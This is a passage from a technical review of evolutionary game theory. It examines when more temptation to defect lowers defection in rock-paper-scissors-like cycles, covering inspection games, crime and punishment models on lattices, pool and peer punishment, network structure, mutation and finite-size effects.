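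It is less certain that defection falls as temptation rises. Guo and colleagues plotted the strategies' shares against temptation, but drew conclusions only about which strategies survive and which one completes the cycle. At α = 0.4, hedgers die out, leaving Szabó and Hauert's game with the same σ and K, so defectors should become rarer as temptation rises. At lower costs, hedgers take over the loners' role and the cycle persists up to b = 2, which makes a similar decline plausible but does not establish it.

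### The four strategies compared

Of these strategies, the loner gives the clearest case of defection falling as temptation rises, even though it has no means of fighting defectors and the smart cooperator has the most.

| Third strategy | What it does to defectors | Why plain cooperators beat it | How defection responds to a higher temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loner | Refuses to play, so defectors get σ instead of b | Two or more cooperators together earn more than the fixed income | Falls steadily above b = 1.0262, at σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1 |
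| Tit-for-tat with inspection cost | Gives them nothing | They cooperate without paying c | The region of universal defection shrinks; the thresholds do not show the trend in the defectors' share |
| Hedger | Gives them nothing | They cooperate without paying α | The cycle persists up to b = 2 at low cost; a fall in defection is plausible but not established |
| Smart cooperator | Gives them nothing and fines them U | They collect the reward W without paying G | Falls gradually as T rises above 1, at U = 1, W = 0.5 and G = 0.6 |

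## Punishers and inspectors: when more temptation brings more enforcement

In the smart-cooperator and loner games, a higher temptation can increase the share of the strategy that beats defectors and so reduce defection. In the inspection game, an older model of crime and policing, more profitable crime leads to more policing but leaves the equilibrium level of crime unchanged.

### The inspection game with two roles

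A citizen decides whether to commit a crime that yields a gain g. At the same time, an inspector decides whether to check on the citizen at a cost k. If the inspector catches a crime, the citizen pays a fine f and the inspector earns a reward r. The gain g corresponds to temptation.

If the fine exceeds the gain and the reward exceeds the cost, no fixed pair of choices can last. Crime pays when nobody inspects, inspection then becomes worthwhile, crime stops paying, and inspectors lose their reason to inspect. In equilibrium, each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let p be the probability of inspection and q the probability of crime. Then

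g − pf = 0, so p = g/f

qr − k = 0, so q = k/r

With g = 2, f = 10, k = 1 and r = 4, inspectors inspect 20 per cent of the time and citizens offend 25 per cent of the time. If the gain doubles to 4, inspection doubles to 40 per cent. If the fine doubles instead, inspection halves to 10 per cent. Crime stays at 25 per cent in both cases.

Tsebelis (1990) argued that under a wide variety of conditions a heavier penalty has no effect on crime in equilibrium. The same holds on average if both sides adjust gradually. Under replicator dynamics, q/(1 − q) grows at the proportional rate g − pf, and p/(1 − p) at the rate qr − k. The two probabilities circle the equilibrium and, as in the model with fixed invasion rates, their averages over a loop equal the equilibrium values. A larger gain can still increase crime for a while, until inspection rises enough to reduce it. This calculation is not taken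 from the sources.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) agreed with Tsebelis that law enforcement should be treated as a game, but replied that a change in one player's payoffs leaves that player's behaviour unchanged only in some games. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics with two more models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more strategies. In both, penalties again affected police behaviour but not the amount of crime. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading, particularly for tax evasion, because mixed strategies do not determine how rational players will act.

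The timing of the choices also matters, because if inspectors could commit in advance to a rate slightly above g/f, no rational citizen would offend. The result also requires that the inspector's reward r not depend on the gain g. If inspectors earned more for catching bigger crimes, r would rise with g and crime would fall.

### Why a cycle can reduce crime

In the inspection game, inspectors respond only to the crime rate, so the inspectors' own costs and rewards determine that rate. Enforcers in a three-strategy cycle also compete with cooperators, so defection can fall. In a well-mixed population, however, a larger gain to defectors is not enough to make it fall.

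In the earlier model with fixed invasion rates, the rate v1 at which defectors invade cooperators does two things at once: it adds defectors and removes cooperators. To separate these effects, let a defector gain g from each cooperator it meets and let the cooperator lose h. With the other two rates set to 1, the payoffs under replicator dynamics are

D: g·C − M

C: M − h·D

M: D − C

where the letters on the right stand for the shares of the strategies. The next table gives the equilibrium shares, calculated here.

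| Defector's gain g | Cooperator's loss h | D | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Doubling the gain alone increases enforcement and leaves defection unchanged, as in the inspection game. Defection falls only when cooperators lose more. Similarly, in the well-mixed equilibrium of the smart-cooperator model, the defector share, G/|S|, does not depend on the temptation.

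A lattice links the two effects. A defector profits from temptation only when it is next to cooperators it can exploit, and those cooperators are the most likely to copy it. In a well-mixed population, enforcers are as likely as cooperators to compare themselves with that defector and copy it. On a lattice, higher temptation therefore mainly makes defectors replace cooperators faster, except where all three strategies meet. This argument does not come from the sources, but it would explain why the reversal appears on lattices even when the modeller raises only the defectors' payoff.

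### Criminals, punishers and ordinary people

*Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) put the inspection game on a square lattice and added ordinary people, who neither commit crimes nor inspect. Everyone belongs to one population and can switch between the three strategies. *A double-edged sword* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2015) used the payoffs below, measured in units of the fine.

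| | Against an ordinary person | Against a criminal | Against a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person earns | 0 | −g | 0 |
| Criminal earns | g | 0 | g − 1 |
| Punisher earns | −k | r − k | −k |

The temptation is again g, which here is also the victim's loss. Criminals exploit ordinary people, punishers beat criminals, and ordinary people displace punishers by avoiding the cost k. The earlier version by Perc and colleagues has the same structure, but its payoff formula deducts the cost once for all four neighbours instead of once per neighbour, so the values of k in the two papers are not comparable.

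In a well-mixed population, all three strategies earn the same when punishers make up a share g of the population and criminals a share k/(g + r). This result and the next table are calculated from the matrix, with k = 0.5 and r = 0.8.

| Temptation g | Ordinary people | Criminals | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
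| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

As g rises, crime falls until g = 0.66, where ordinary people disappear, and then rises. The victim's loss causes the entire fall. If we use separate variables, g for the criminal's gain and h for the victim's loss, the criminals' share is k/(h + r), which does not depend on g. A greater loss makes being a punisher more attractive than being an ordinary person, so fewer criminals are enough to sustain the punishers.

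Perc and Szolnoki found a similar pattern in lattice simulations at the same k and r. As g rose, criminals and ordinary people both became rarer until ordinary people died out. Crime then increased until only criminals remained. Perc and colleagues had earlier found a sharp drop in crime just before ordinary people disappeared. They attribute the drop to the usual effect of higher temptation, which benefits the criminals' predator, here the inspectors. But both models raise the victim's loss along with the criminal's gain, so we cannot tell from the simulations with ordinary people how much each contributes.

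Crime rises again at high temptation for two reasons. Without ordinary people there is no cycle, so a larger gain simply strengthens criminals against punishers. Criminals also collect g from punishers, so once g exceeds 1 they profit even when they are fined. In contrast, a defector who meets a smart cooperator loses U however high the temptation is.

Punishers can die out on the lattice because the criminals next to them can earn more than they do. At k = 0.5 and r = 0.8, two adjacent punishers surrounded by criminals earn 0.4 each, and the criminals beside them earn g − 1. The criminals therefore earn more than the paired punishers above g = 1.4, and more than a lone punisher surrounded by criminals above g = 2.2. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, a rare punisher always earns r − k per encounter while most criminals earn nothing, so punishers never die out.

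Raising the inspection cost, k, can have equally odd effects. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, Perc and colleagues found that it barely changed the three shares until k reached 0.5625, where inspectors suddenly took over the whole lattice. At k = 0.6075, criminals suddenly took over instead. The outcome in this region depends on which strategy disappears first. If criminals eliminate the ordinary people first, the remaining inspectors eliminate the criminals, but if ordinary people eliminate the inspectors first, criminals take over the lattice.

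Perc and colleagues present the cycle as a possible reason why crime keeps returning. They point to robbery in the United States, which rose from the 1960s, fluctuated around 200 cases per 100,000 people for two decades, and fell from the 1990s. The comparison is loose, because the overall share of each strategy stays constant on a large lattice. The model would produce national waves only if many places moved through the cycle together.

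### Six transitions as temptation rises

In the second part of their study, Perc and Szolnoki divided punishers into three grades. Light and medium punishers pay one-third and two-thirds of the full cost, and their rewards and the fines they impose shrink in proportion. Heavy punishers are the same as the punishers in the simpler model. With k = 0.5 and r = 1.5, raising g alone took the population through seven stages.

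| Stage | Punishers present | Others present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Ordinary people and criminals |
| 2 | Light | Criminals |
| 3 | Light and medium | Criminals |
| 4 | Medium | Criminals |
| 5 | Medium and heavy | Criminals |
| 6 | Heavy | Criminals |
| 7 | None | Criminals |

After ordinary people had disappeared, raising temptation increased crime where criminals faced one grade of punisher and reduced it where two grades coexisted. To see why, Perc and Szolnoki simulated only criminals, light punishers and medium punishers, starting every run from the same prepared blocks.

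| Temptation g | Punishers that survived | Criminals' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Light | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | Light and medium | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Medium | 0.40 |

At g = 0.5, medium punishers were better at defeating criminals, but light punishers outcompeted them because they gave up less income to punish. Once the medium punishers died out, criminals recovered, because light punishers could coexist with them but not eliminate them. At g = 0.9, the mixture of criminals and medium punishers displaced the mixture of criminals and light punishers. At g = 0.7, neither mixture eliminated the other. Medium punishers reduced the criminals' income, and light punishers benefited from this while giving up less of their own.

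On the lattice, crime fell as g rose even when light and medium punishers were both present and no ordinary people remained. Since there were no ordinary people to suffer a loss, a larger gain to criminals was enough to reduce crime. In a well-mixed population, light and medium punishers earn the same only when the criminals' share is k/r, which is one-third here, whatever the temptation.

Grading the punishment reduced crime only at low temptation. Over a wide range of temptation, the population with three grades of punishment had more criminals than the one with heavy punishers alone.

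### Punishment in groups

In public goods games, temptation rises as the multiplier on contributions falls. In a group of five, withholding a contribution of 1 leaves a player 0.6 better off when the multiplier is 2 and 0.3 better off when it is 3.5. Most studies of punishment in these games hold the multiplier fixed and vary the fine and the cost of punishing, so they are more informative about when a cycle forms than about how defection responds to temptation.

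Peer punishers, who lose payoff only when they fine defectors, usually do not form a cycle, because plain cooperators have no steady advantage over them. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) found in *Punish, but not too hard* that, with a multiplier of 3.8, large enough fines let punishing cooperators replace plain ones, and still larger fines eliminated defectors.

Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, found an exception when the cost of punishing was very high. With a multiplier of 2 and a cost of 0.8 per defector punished, peer punishers, cooperators and defectors coexisted at fines between 1.48 and 2.10. Along the border between punishers and defectors, fines and costs reduced incomes so much that players did better by cooperating without punishing. These cooperators formed a layer one player thick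 and drifted into the punishers' territory. Defectors broke through where the cooperators accumulated.

Pool punishers pay a fixed amount into a fund whether or not anyone defects, so plain cooperators always have an advantage over them, which allows a cycle. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) mapped the results for three multipliers in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*. At a cost of 0.01 and a multiplier of 2, raising the fine changed the population from defectors alone to a mixture of defectors and punishers, then to punishers alone, and finally to a cycle of all three strategies. At a multiplier of 3.5, the punishers-only stage was missing.

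For fines in that stage, defection is therefore absent in the harsher dilemma but present in the milder one. This resembles the reversal, but no cycle operates at those fines. At a multiplier of 2, plain cooperators die out there, so they cannot free-ride on the punishers.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* derives a similar cycle with strong pool punishment on networks, where it prevents universal defection. Peer punishers can also take the free rider's place in the cycle. When Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó reduced both the cost and the fine of peer punishment to a quarter, they found that defectors beat peer punishers, peer punishers beat pool punishers, and pool punishers beat defectors.

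### Hired punishers

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021), in *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*, studied punishers who take a share of the common pot without contributing to it. These punishers pay a fixed cost to watch the group, and they fine defectors. Everyone may also pay a tax, which the group's punishers split. The multiplier, which sets the temptation, stayed at 3.

Without a tax, punishers took over when the cost of enforcement was low, leaving no one to contribute to the pot. At a higher cost, punishers and cooperators coexisted without defectors. At a still higher cost, cooperators beat punishers, punishers beat defectors and defectors beat cooperators. At the highest costs, only defectors remained.

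With a tax of 0.2 per player in each group, the cycle disappeared. A comparison of incomes, not in the paper, suggests why. Contributing costs a cooperator a net 0.4 per group, so without a tax, a cooperator earns more than a punisher with the same four partners whenever enforcement costs more than 0.4. A tax of 0.2 raises 1 per group. A lone punisher keeps all of it, so the cooperator earns more only if enforcement costs over 1.4. If the four partners are also punishers, the tax would be split five ways and the threshold is 0.6. When enforcement costs between 0.6 and 1.4, cooperators spread where punishers are common and punishers spread where they are rare. A cycle requires cooperators to beat punishers consistently, but at these costs the two can coexist.

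The tax also made the outcome very sensitive to the cost of enforcement. At a fine of 0.2 and a cost of 0.87, a mixture of punishers and cooperators drove out defectors. At a cost of 0.88, defectors replaced the cooperators and coexisted with the punishers. A tax does not always prevent a cycle. One forms in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, where the punishers also contribute to the common pot.

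### Defectors who shield the punishers

Defectors can also punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) added two punishing strategies to the public goods game, cooperators who fine defectors and defectors who fine cooperators, with the same costs and fines for both.

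With a multiplier of 3, punishing defectors beat punishing cooperators in direct competition at every fine and cost. Ordinary defectors change this outcome. Near cooperators, they earn more than punishing defectors because they do not pay to punish, so they spread into the punishing defectors' territory. Punishing cooperators follow and replace the ordinary defectors.

Szolnoki and Perc demonstrated the effect by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators among punishing defectors. The larger cluster had no protection and shrank. The smaller one was protected by a thin layer of ordinary defectors and eventually took over the lattice.

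When punishment cost less, the three strategies persisted in a cycle. Szolnoki and Perc did not vary the multiplier here, but the cost of punishment, like temptation, changed how fast one strategy invaded another. They measured the speed of each border at different costs, a test that is missing for the smart-cooperator model. As punishment became more expensive, ordinary defectors invaded punishing defectors faster, while the other two invasions slowed. Punishing cooperators, who prey on ordinary defectors, gained the most and eventually took over completely. The measurements therefore confirm the link between faster invasion and a benefit to the invader's predator, although the change came from the cost of punishment rather than the temptation to defect.

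### When the public withholds punishment

The cycle in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* consists of defenders of democratic institutions, disruptors who break democratic norms, and a public that tolerates the disruptors and penalises defenders for confronting them. Defenders beat disruptors, the public displaces defenders, and disruptors exploit the public. The paper cites separate evidence that people tolerate disruptors and that people penalise defenders, but notes that nobody has directly tested whether the same people do both.

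The population is well-mixed, and six numbers describe how a rare strategy fares when almost everyone uses another one.

| Rare strategy | Grows at rate | Declines at rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptors | b_A, among the public | a_A, among defenders |
| Defenders | b_D, among disruptors | a_D, among the public |
| Public | b_P, among defenders | a_P, among disruptors |

The temptation is b_A. If a_A·a_D·a_P is greater than b_A·b_D·b_P, the equilibrium is unstable and the population moves towards an endless cycle in which almost everyone uses one strategy, then the next. Each strategy's period of dominance eventually lasts (a_A·a_D·a_P)/(b_A·b_D·b_P) times as long as it did one circuit earlier. If all the rates of decline are 1.2 and all the rates of growth are 1, each period is about 73 per cent longer. In a finite population, a strategy can die out during one of these periods, and the cycle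 then continues only if something reintroduces it.

A higher temptation makes this condition harder to meet, so it can replace repeated surges of disruption with a stable mixture. By a calculation from the paper's formulas, raising the temptation b_A also lowers the disruptors' equilibrium share only if a_D is greater than b_P. In that case, defenders are at a greater disadvantage where the public is common. A higher temptation reduces the public's share, so defenders need fewer disruptors to sustain them. If a_D equals b_P, the disruptors' share does not change, as in the inspection game.

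The paper also considers a version in which the public, when rare, can spread among disruptors at a rate c_P. Disruptors spread among the public at a rate c_A, which is the temptation in this version. The public and disruptors then exclude defenders if c_P is at least b_D·c_A/(c_A + a_D), and this threshold rises with temptation.

In an invented example, c_P is 0.6 and every other rate is 1. Defenders, the enforcers, die out, and disruptors make up 63 per cent of the population. If the temptation c_A rises to 3, defenders can survive with a share of 9 per cent, but the disruptors' share also rises, to 71 per cent.

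## How the network and the simulation affect the measured shares

In these models, the falling share of defectors is a long-run average. That average is easy to measure on a large square lattice, because the shares soon stop changing. On other networks the shares can rise and fall indefinitely, and in a small population a strategy can die out by chance.

### Local cycles that average out

The symmetric rock-paper-scissors model is the simplest case of the earlier model with fixed invasion rates, with all three rates equal. Szabó and Fáth report that on a square lattice each strategy ends up with a third of the population, whatever the starting mixture. The shares overshoot at first, but the oscillations die away.

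Individual sites keep changing strategy. Invasion fronts advance by about one site per Monte Carlo step, and the chance that a player has not yet been replaced falls by about 40 per cent per step. Every site passes through the three strategies in the same order, but players affect only their neighbours, so distant sites go through the cycle at different times, as in Durrett and Levin's simulations.

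The correlation length is about 2.8 sites. This means that the excess chance that two players have the same strategy, over what it would be if their strategies were independent, falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 2.8 sites between them, and is almost zero at 30 sites.

A lattice of a million players contains thousands of independent patches, so its overall shares stay almost constant. The standard deviation of a strategy's share is roughly 3/L, where L is the number of players per side. This estimate is based on the correlation length and is not from the review. The standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points for L = 1,000 and 3 points for L = 100. For L = 10 it is about 30 points, almost as large as the share itself, and one strategy does sometimes die out in simulations of that size.

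In a well-mixed population, which has no separate patches, the shares follow the closed loops described earlier, and the size of the loop depends on the starting mixture. A finite population also drifts at random from one loop to another. In their review of cyclic dominance, Szolnoki and colleagues note that two of the three strategies die out after a time roughly proportional to the number of players.

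### Why pair approximation fails on the square lattice

Pair approximation, which Tainaka used to explain his election model, assumes that the strategies of a player's neighbours are independent of one another once the player's strategy is known.

Its prediction for the symmetric model follows from a short argument, worked out here. When a predator replaces its prey, the link between them becomes a matching one. The replaced player also has three other neighbours. Links to those with the prey's strategy stop matching, and links to those with the predator's strategy begin to match. Let a be the probability that a neighbour has the same strategy as a given player, and b the probability that it has one particular other strategy. The number of matching links stays constant if

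1 + 3(b − a) = 0

Since a + 2b = 1, a is 5/9 and b is 2/9, so neighbours should match 56 per cent of the time. In the simulations that Szabó and Fáth describe, neighbours match 74 per cent of the time, and the correlation length is three times the predicted 0.91.

The approximation's assumption of independence fails because the square lattice has many short loops. Two of the replaced player's other neighbours each have a second neighbour in common with the invader, which completes a two-by-two square. These two are therefore more likely to have the invader's strategy already than the approximation assumes. An invasion then breaks fewer links between players with the same strategy, so larger clusters can last.

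Pair approximation also predicts growing oscillations, which do not occur on the lattice. Calculations that track blocks of four or nine sites include the lattice's short loops and correctly predict that the oscillations die away.

The method depends only on the number of neighbours, so it gives the same result for a square lattice and a random regular graph with four neighbours per player. It suits the random graph better because loops there are long.

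### What a few random contacts do

Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák, in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, added long-range contacts to the symmetric model in two ways. In one version, each interaction had a fixed probability of involving a player chosen from the whole population instead of a neighbour. In the other, they permanently rewired some of the lattice's links at random before the simulation began, and every player still had four neighbours.

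The three shares can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents a population with only one strategy. The point stays still when the shares are steady and traces a loop when they oscillate regularly. The loop's area, as a fraction of the triangle's area, measures how large the oscillations are.

| Long-range contacts | Oscillations begin | One strategy takes over |
|---|---|---|
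| Temporary | at 2% of contacts | above 17% |
| Permanent | at 6.7% of links | not even when all links are random |

Random contacts synchronize the patches. A strategy that happens to be common overall gains from its prey in every patch at once, including patches where it was rare. Temporary contacts can probably have this effect at a lower frequency than permanent links because they keep reaching new places, whereas a permanent link always joins the same two.

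When all links are random but fixed, the loop traced by the three strategies' shares covers 98 per cent of the triangle of possible shares, so each strategy comes close to extinction in every cycle. When every contact is random and temporary, the oscillations no longer grow as they do under partial mixing, and the shares follow the closed loops of a well-mixed population.

In *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, Szolnoki and Szabó repeated the experiment with permanent links on six lattices. Oscillations began when about 1 per cent of links were random on a three-dimensional cubic lattice, about 7 per cent on all the two-dimensional lattices, and 21 per cent on a practically one-dimensional, ladder-shaped lattice. How often a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours made little difference.

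When all the links were random and each player had three neighbours, the loop covered 75 per cent of the triangle. With six neighbours, one strategy took over even when only about 40 per cent of the links were random.

Movement makes a population more sensitive to random links. In *Zealots tame oscillations in the spatial rock-paper-scissors game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016), neighbouring players could swap places. On a perfectly regular square lattice, even frequent swapping caused no oscillations. But when nine in ten events were swaps, rewiring 0.2 per cent of the links was enough to start them.

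The same simulations included players who never changed strategy. With one such player in a thousand, the oscillations no longer ended in a takeover, and at 5 per cent they practically disappeared. The strategies these players used hardly mattered, because their main effect was to interrupt the waves of invasion.

### Loners and tit-for-tat on random graphs

Payoff-based games behave similarly. Szabó and Hauert ran their loner game on random regular graphs with four neighbours per player, using the same payoffs and noise as on the square lattice. The table gives the temptation b at which each change occurred.

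| Change | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.026 | 1.039 | 1.049 |
| Shares begin to oscillate | none | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| One strategy takes over | none | about 1.82 | about 1.85 |

Pair approximation, which misses the steady shares on the lattice, comes close to all three thresholds on the random graph.

The upper threshold is not sharp in a finite population. At b = 1.8, slightly below the threshold, about 87 per cent of runs with a million players ended with only loners and the other 13 per cent with only defectors. Loners take over if cooperators die out first.

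In the tit-for-tat game on random regular graphs, Szolnoki and colleagues found that oscillations appeared, vanished and reappeared as the inspection cost c rose. They held the temptation at b = 1.6 and simulated 25 million players.

| Inspection cost c | Shares |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | oscillate |
| 0.08 | steady |
| 0.125 to 0.17 | oscillate, more widely as c rises |
| 0.25 | steady |
| higher still | only defectors remain |

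Raising the temptation, b, could also make the shares oscillate. At c = 0.1, the oscillations began small and grew as b increased. At c = 0.2, they reached full size as soon as they appeared, so a slight increase in b could replace constant shares with large swings.

### What a share means when the population oscillates

The natural measure of a strategy's share in an oscillating population is its average over complete cycles. By that measure, the reversal with loners occurs on the random graph as well as the lattice. Szabó and Hauert averaged over more than 300 cycles in the oscillating range and found that the defectors' share on the random graph kept falling as temptation rose, as long as the three strategies coexisted.

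Above b = 1.485, the defectors' highest and lowest shares moved quickly away from the average. A higher temptation can therefore mean fewer defectors on average but more at the peak of each cycle, so assessing the worst moments requires the maximum share as well as the long-run average.

In the largest oscillations, each strategy in turn occupies nearly the whole population, and its average share is roughly the fraction of time it dominates. This fraction can change even when the loop in the triangle barely does. In Szolnoki and colleagues' pair-approximation results for tit-for-tat at b = 1.95, raising the inspection cost from 0.25 to 0.43 lengthened the spells of near-universal defection but left the loops practically identical.

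Stopping in the middle of a cycle distorts the average. Suppose the defectors' share swings smoothly 30 percentage points above and below its mean. Averaging over 1.5 cycles can give an error of about 6 points, enough to create or conceal a reversal. Over 300.5 cycles, the error is at most about 0.03 points.

Once one strategy takes over, there is no long-run mixture to average. In the loner game at b = 1.8, averaging the finished runs would give 13 per cent defectors, but no run ended with that share, so it is more useful to report the probability of each strategy taking over.

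### Accidental extinction and mutation

When the shares swing widely, the rarest strategy may die out by chance even in a very large population. Szolnoki and colleagues saw such extinctions on networks of up to 25 million players. A larger population may offer little extra protection, because a declining strategy can shrink exponentially. If its share halves at every step, it falls from half of 25 million players to a single player in about 24 steps. A population a hundred times larger would delay this by only about seven steps.

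Modellers therefore let a few players change strategy at random. Szolnoki and colleagues changed one player in 100,000 after every Monte Carlo step, or 250 players in their largest population. The smart-cooperator study used a rate of one in a million updates, which is about one random change per step on a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses a rate of one in 100,000 for eight strategies on a lattice of 200 by 200.

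Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, tested how well mutation corrects the errors caused by small lattices. They used Szabó and Hauert's public goods game with loners and found errors near both ends of the range of multipliers, r, in which the three strategies coexist. On a 200 by 200 lattice without mutation, defectors died out at r = 2.02 and loners could die out at r = 4.6. A mutation rate of one in a million restored the shares found on a 2,000 by 2,000 lattice.

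The first of these errors could exaggerate the reversal. Defection in this game falls as r decreases towards 2, so if defectors died out by chance near that point, the fall would look larger than it is.

The right mutation rate depends on the lattice size and the payoffs. Shen and colleagues found ranges of mutation rates that reproduced the large-lattice shares.

| Lattice | At r = 2.02 | At r = 4.6 |
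|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| 200 by 200 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |

Random strategy changes must be frequent enough to bring back lost strategies in time, but rare enough not to alter the shares. In a related game with eight strategies, no rate worked on the 50 by 50 lattice, and a rate of one in a million on the 200 by 200 lattice still left a gap.

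High mutation rates break up the clusters that cooperation depends on. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) simulated cooperators and defectors, with and without the power to punish. For one set of payoffs, punishing cooperators dominated until the mutation rate reached about one in 1,000. At about one in 100 or more, defectors took over almost completely, much as they would in a well-mixed population.

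Rare mutations can also shorten a simulation without changing how it ends. When only punishing and plain cooperators remained, they earned the same payoff, and neither spread much. With a mutation rate of one in a million, defectors occasionally appeared and spread among the plain cooperators. Punishers then replaced the defectors and soon occupied most of the lattice.

A mutation rate this low does little to suppress oscillations. In the well-mixed model with equal invasion rates, mutation turns the closed loops into inward spirals. The equations in the cyclic-dominance review imply that a small oscillation shrinks at rate 3μ if players switch to each of the other two strategies at rate μ. With μ at one in a million, it shrinks by only about 3 per cent in 10,000 units of time.

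Mutation can restore a lost strategy only if a few isolated newcomers can spread. Loners can spread among defectors, but at the payoffs of the main smart-cooperator simulations, a lone smart cooperator surrounded by defectors has less than one chance in a million of converting a neighbour before it becomes a defector itself. A lattice of a million players produces only a few thousand such newcomers in 10,000 steps. If smart cooperators die out and defectors take over, mutation is therefore very unlikely to bring smart cooperators back during a typical run.

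This calculation, which is not in the paper, implies that a two-by-two block of M players would at first expand even at T = 1, where defectors dominated. M may therefore be nearly absent there partly because it does not form new groups after plain cooperators have eliminated the original ones. Placing blocks of M among the defectors at T = 1 would show whether the population returns to near-universal defection.

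### Why sharp boundaries disappear

Without mutation, a strategy that dies out stays at zero, so it disappears at a definite temptation. Mutation keeps reintroducing the strategy, which turns the sharp corner in the graph of its share against temptation into a smooth curve. Lee and colleagues therefore avoid the term "phases", which physicists use for ranges of payoffs in which a particular set of strategies survives. They treat a strategy as unviable if its share is proportional to the mutation rate.

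That criterion can be applied by raising the mutation rate tenfold. If a strategy's share then rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent, mutation is sustaining it, whereas a strategy whose share stays at 5 per cent can sustain itself.

Szolnoki and colleagues did draw phase boundaries for the tit-for-tat game, and they state that their small mutation rate did not move the boundaries. The two positions are compatible if modellers use mutation only to keep the simulation going and locate each boundary by checking which strategies can persist without it. Mutation still makes the exact location harder to see, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

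### Size, run length and starting pattern

Repeating a simulation on a larger lattice can fail to reveal that the results depend on lattice size. In Shen and colleagues' game at r = 2.02, the results without mutation looked stable from 50 to 800 players per side but differed from those at 2,000 per side. Shen and colleagues recommend varying the mutation rate as well as the lattice size, which would have revealed the error.

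How long a simulation must run also depends on the payoffs. In the tit-for-tat game, 1,000 steps were enough for the shares to settle at low temptation and low inspection cost, but more than 20,000 were needed near the boundary between steady and oscillating shares. If every temptation is run for the same number of steps, a graph can therefore show long-run shares at one end and temporary ones at the other.

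A random starting pattern favours combinations of strategies that form quickly. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* points out that a more stable combination can lose if it forms slowly, because one of its strategies may die out first. On a very large lattice, each combination has a chance to form somewhere, and the most stable one can then spread. Once researchers know which combinations are possible, they can give them a more equal chance by placing them side by side in prepared areas, as the review recommends.

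### Testing a claimed reversal

The following procedure brings these checks together. No single source sets it out in this form.

1. Run the game without the third strategy. Defection should rise with temptation, or already be universal. Otherwise there is nothing to reverse.
2. Add the third strategy and simulate at least four temptations, keeping every other payoff fixed. Include several at which all three strategies persist, so that a shift within the cycle is not confused with the third strategy's recovery from near extinction.
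3. Plot the shares over time before averaging them. If they are steady, double the run length and check that the averages stay the same. If they oscillate, average over many complete cycles and report the highest and lowest shares too.
4. Repeat the runs on lattices with, for example, 400, 800 and 1,600 players per side, and at mutation rates of one in 10 million, one in a million and one in 100,000. The fall in defection should be much larger than the differences between these runs.
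5. Start some runs from random mixtures and others from large blocks of each strategy. Include blocks of the third strategy at any temptation where it seems unable to survive.
6. Measure how fast each border moves at every temptation, and use the share formula to check whether the changes in speed could account for the fall in defection.
7. Repeat the comparison on a random regular graph. If defection falls there too, the reversal does not depend on the short loops of the lattice. If one strategy takes over, report how often each ending occurs instead of an average share.

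## When the cycle breaks and one strategy takes over

The share formula holds only while all three strategies survive. If one dies out, the strategy it used to beat takes over. For example, when enforcers (M) vanish first, defectors replace the cooperators.

### The slowest invader usually survives

Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species*, studied survival in a finite well-mixed population with fixed invasion rates, where chance eventually eliminates two of the three strategies. They found what they call the law of the weakest, in which the strategy with the lowest invasion rate is the most likely survivor in populations of more than about 100, and its probability of surviving approaches 1 as the population grows.

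The explanation starts from the closed loops that the shares follow in a well-mixed population. In the earlier notation, where defectors invade cooperators at rate v1, cooperators invade M at v2 and M invades defectors at v3, the quantity that stays constant on each loop is

D^v2 · C^v3 · M^v1

Random events push the population from one loop to another until it reaches a loop where one strategy is down to a single individual. M's share has the exponent v1 in the product. If v1 is the lowest rate, M's share must fall further than the others to change the product by the same amount, so M comes closest to extinction.

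Suppose v1 is 0.2, the other two rates are 0.4, and the population has 10,000 members. According to the formula, the loop that reduces M to one individual never takes defectors or cooperators below about 65. Chance is therefore far more likely to eliminate M, after which the defectors, who were the slowest invaders, replace the cooperators. In *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, West, Mobilia and Rucklidge (2017) describe the same effect in ecological terms, saying that the weakest species prevails because it favours the predator of its own predator.

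In the smart-cooperator model, defectors invade slowly at a temptation of 1, so the near-universal defection there may be a case of the weakest strategy surviving. However, Berr and colleagues derived their law for well-mixed populations with fixed rates.

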